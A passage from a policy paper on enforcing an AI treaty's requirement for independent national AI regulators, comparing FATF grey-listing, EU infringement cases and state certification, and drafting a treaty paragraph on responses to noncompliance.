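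### Public listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Unlike the FAA, it does not control a market. Its standards require financial supervisors to have adequate money, staff and technical means, and enough operational independence to resist undue influence. They therefore cover both parts of the duty an AI treaty would impose.

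In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries compare a state's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations. They separately judge how well the system works against 11 outcomes, one of which is supervision. A state with serious failings normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, it agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on FATF's public "grey list". It comes off the list after completing the plan and passing an on-site visit. For the highest-risk states, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks and, in some cases, countermeasures.

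Most of the penalty for being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes from banks, which treat business with listed countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That may overstate the effect, since some countries are already in economic trouble when FATF lists them. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, and she attributed much of this to market pressure.

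By the mid-2020s FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries and removed more than 80 of them after reforms. These figures show that listing gets laws passed and plans completed, but not that it reduces money laundering.

An AI list would probably have less force at first than FATF's lists. Banks already had departments that checked customers for financial crime, and FATF's lists gave them a reason to charge customers from listed countries more or refuse them. Few buyers of AI services know or care which regulator supervised the training. An AI list would need insurers, cloud providers or public purchasers to act on it.

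### EU infringement action

The European Commission can take a member state to court for not setting up a regulator. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the state two months to reply, and then a reasoned opinion. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to declare a breach. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can bring a second action, which may lead to a financial penalty (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judicial activities*).

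The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, shows how long enforcement can take. It required each state to have a national coordinator with proper powers by February 2024. The Commission sent letters to six states that April, and Estonia and Slovakia then complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states*. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Spain and the other four states (Czechia, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal) to court (Euronews, 2025).

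Spain had not given its coordinator the necessary powers or set the penalties for violations, and did not dispute this. According to *Case C-841/25* (Official Journal of the EU, 2026), the Commission sent its letter in July 2024 and its reasoned opinion in December 2024, then filed the case on 17 December 2025. That was 22 months after the deadline, long enough for a frontier developer to complete several training runs. The Commission asked only for a declaration and costs.

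Sometimes the Commission is slower to begin. States had until 30 December 2023 to name their authorities under the EU's deforestation law. The Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The EU had twice postponed the law's main duties, which may have made the matter seem less urgent.

Most member states missed the August 2025 deadline to designate their AI Act authorities. In a letter published by epicenter.works, 31 organisations urged the European Commission to act immediately. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warns that the Commission "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against such states. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done so. For part of that time, the Commission was asking to delay parts of the Act,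 which would have made infringement proceedings awkward.

The EU can act quickly and impose heavy fines when it chooses to. In September 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for continuing to run the Turów coal mine in breach of an interim order. Poland later settled the dispute with the Czech Republic, but *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) confirms that the settlement did not cancel the penalties retroactively. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. An AI treaty's secretariat could not collect a fine this way from a rich host state, because the host state would be paying the secretariat.

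### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining audits with trade limits. A new International AI Organization would certify states rather than firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states.

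A common weakness of sanctions is that each government would prefer others to bear the cost. Under one version of the proposal, a state could keep its own certificate only if its laws contained the trade restrictions. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly state would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one important market left, others might follow.

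To be certified, a state would have to adopt the international rules in law and be able to enforce them reliably. The rules could include licences for large models, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. At a state's request, the organisation would also monitor firms there, while the state kept the power to punish them. This would let a small country qualify without building its own testing laboratory.

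The test omits independence from ministers and developers, so a well-equipped regulator that approved every application on a minister's orders could qualify. A certificate would therefore have to confirm four things:

- the regulator has each of the powers in paragraph 1 and is separate from promotional bodies
- every safeguard in paragraph 3, or its substitute in paragraph 4, works in practice
- the regulator has shown that it can perform the tasks in paragraph 5
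- reviewers had full access and found no serious loss of independence since the last visit

The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its military trained dangerous models without a licence.

Imports are harder to control than Trager and colleagues' comparison with aircraft suggests, although they recognise that software poses a problem. Customs officers can identify an aircraft, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. As more firms use AI, a ban on every product with AI in its supply chain would come close to a ban on trade. Limiting the ban to models, cloud services and chips would lose some leverage, but officials could check those imports.

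The scheme is still a proposal, and governments have since moved in different directions. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips, but the next administration withdrew it in May. The groups depended mainly on security ties with the United States, not on the quality of a country's AI regulator. More recently, Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that another 20 countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it, but that the United States opposes international regulation. A monitoring body could supply the findings for certification, but without the United States it would lack the most important market and most of the leading developers.

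### How much market access can achieve

Trade restrictions work best against a state that needs foreign customers or chips and has competitors ready to replace it. A Gulf state that buys its chips from America and rents computing to foreign firms could lose a whole industry if other countries refused to deal with it, which would cost far more than funding a proper regulator.

The United States is in a different position. Losing European customers would cost its developers a great deal, but those customers would lose access to some of the best models, and European governments would soon hear complaints from their own firms. American companies also design most advanced AI chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making those chips, but both rely on the United States for their security and are unlikely to stop supplying it over a captured regulator. China has a large home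 market and has spent years preparing for foreign restrictions.

The parties that most need to trust each other's regulators are therefore the hardest to punish. Under paragraph 4(h), inspectors confirm the tests before training is licensed, and a more promising response for these parties is to extend that rule to any regulator that reviewers no longer trust. Either country could still turn the inspectors away, and no measure in the table would force it to fix a regulator that its leaders wanted to keep weak.

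A treaty must also keep the offending state's duties in force, so it should respond to a breach by suspending the state's privileges. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach can let other parties suspend the agreement itself. That is sensible for a trade deal, but suspending a ban on unlicensed training would let a reckless government do the training it wanted to do.

### Selective use of findings

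A powerful state can also use a weak regulator as an excuse to restrict a commercial or political rival. The FAA, an American agency, rates other countries by itself, although it applies international standards. While Mexico was in Category 2, American airlines could add flights between the two countries, but Mexican airlines could not. A safety measure can therefore benefit the rating state's own industry even when the rating is justified.

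FATF's members decide collectively which states to list, which spreads the power but does not remove politics. In 2021 India's foreign minister credited his government's efforts with keeping Pakistan on the grey list. FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States rated it non-compliant on company ownership and on the supervision of professions such as lawyers. The United States was not listed, because under FATF's rules a state needs failings across many areas before it faces listing. A small country with similar faults in those two areas would also have avoided it. But members negotiate these rules, and the largest members have the most influence.

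Trager and colleagues want a governing board that prevents states from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. For an AI treaty, separating fact-finding from the choice of response is a more useful protection. Reviewers would establish the facts, a panel of independent experts would apply responses listed in advance in the treaty, and the state's competitors would have no vote. The panel would have to publish its reasons and explain why it treated a case differently from an earlier one. Governments could still restrict trade on national security grounds, but they could not present the restriction as a decision made under the treaty.

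### Inability and unwillingness

Scholars disagree about why states break treaties. In 1993 Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most violations come from unclear rules, limited capacity and slow change, so help and discussion work better than sanctions. Three years later George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties ask for little more than states would do anyway, and that a treaty demanding a real sacrifice needs enforcement. Help and discussion suit a duty to create a contact office, but a duty to let a regulator stop a national champion's training run demands the kind of sacrifice that Downs and his colleagues thought needed enforcement.

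The kind of failure is often the best clue to whether a state was unable to comply or chose not to. A government may lack the money and people to hire cybersecurity experts, but it needs neither to refrain from dismissing the regulator's head or telephoning about a licence. A breach of a duty to refrain is therefore nearly always a choice, unless the constitution prevents a safeguard, which paragraph 4 covers.

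When staff, equipment or laws are missing, reviewers can judge whether the government was unable or unwilling to provide them by looking at what it did with the means it had. They can also check whether it asked for help before the finding or only afterwards, and whether it accepted the help. A ministry that doubled its spending on AI promotion while the regulator's posts stayed empty would struggle to argue that it lacked the money. Refusing access to files also suggests unwillingness, although a badly organised office may have lost them.

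Some states have the money and a government that tries to comply, but still fail. Poland did in January 2026, when its president vetoed the government's bill to implement the Digital Services Act. Penalties may help a government in that position win over its opponents, or may let those opponents blame foreigners. A short extension, with full restrictions on AI training in the meantime, seems the safest response.

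In October 2024 FATF decided that the least developed countries would generally not be a priority for listing unless they posed a significant risk, and that they would get two years to improve instead of one. This avoids discouraging banks from doing business in economies that have little influence on global money laundering.

An AI treaty can only partly distinguish between states that are unable to comply and states that are unwilling. An untested model is equally dangerous whether the regulator is poor or corrupt, so the restriction on training should be the same in both cases. Beyond that, a state that is unable to comply should get specialists, money and time, while one that is unwilling should lose privileges and, eventually, trade. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge a government's motives, but if the restriction doesn't depend on their judgment, such a mistake will not leave a dangerous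 training run unsupervised.

An illustrative eighth paragraph, on the response to failure, could read:

> 8\. (a) Within 30 days after reviewers publish a finding that a Party does not meet this Article, the Party and the Secretariat shall agree on an action plan with dates and publish it. If they do not agree, the panel in subparagraph (c) shall set the plan.
>
> (b) If the finding shows that a host State's regulator cannot be relied on to license or halt training, no new training above the thresholds shall begin in that State until inspectors under this Agreement have confirmed the safety tests and approved the training in writing. Training already under way shall stop after 30 days unless the inspectors have approved it. This subparagraph applies whatever the cause of the failure.
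>
> (c) A panel of nine independent experts shall decide whether the failure results mainly from inability or from unwillingness. No expert shall be a national of the Party concerned or have a financial interest in a developer. The panel shall consider whether the Party asked for and accepted assistance, used the means available to it, and gave reviewers full access.
>
> (d) If the failure results mainly from inability, the panel may extend the plan and shall ask the assistance fund and other Parties to provide specialists or money. It shall impose no measure under subparagraph (e).
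>
> (e) If the failure results mainly from unwillingness, the panel shall:
>
> (i) after 90 days, suspend the Party's votes and committee seats under this Agreement, and other Parties' reliance on its regulator's assessments; and
>
> (ii) after 180 days, require the other Parties to stop supplying AI chips and large-scale computing to developers in that State and to stop buying access to new models trained there.
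>
> (f) The panel shall publish its reasons and treat similar failures alike. No Party shall present a trade restriction as a response to a failure under this Article unless the panel has required it.
>
> (g) A Party under any of these measures remains bound by all its duties under this Agreement. A Party may appeal the panel's decisions to an arbitral tribunal, but the restrictions in subparagraph (b) shall remain in force during the appeal.
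>
> (h) Reviewers shall return within 30 days after the Party reports that it has corrected the failure. If they confirm the correction, all measures shall end at once.
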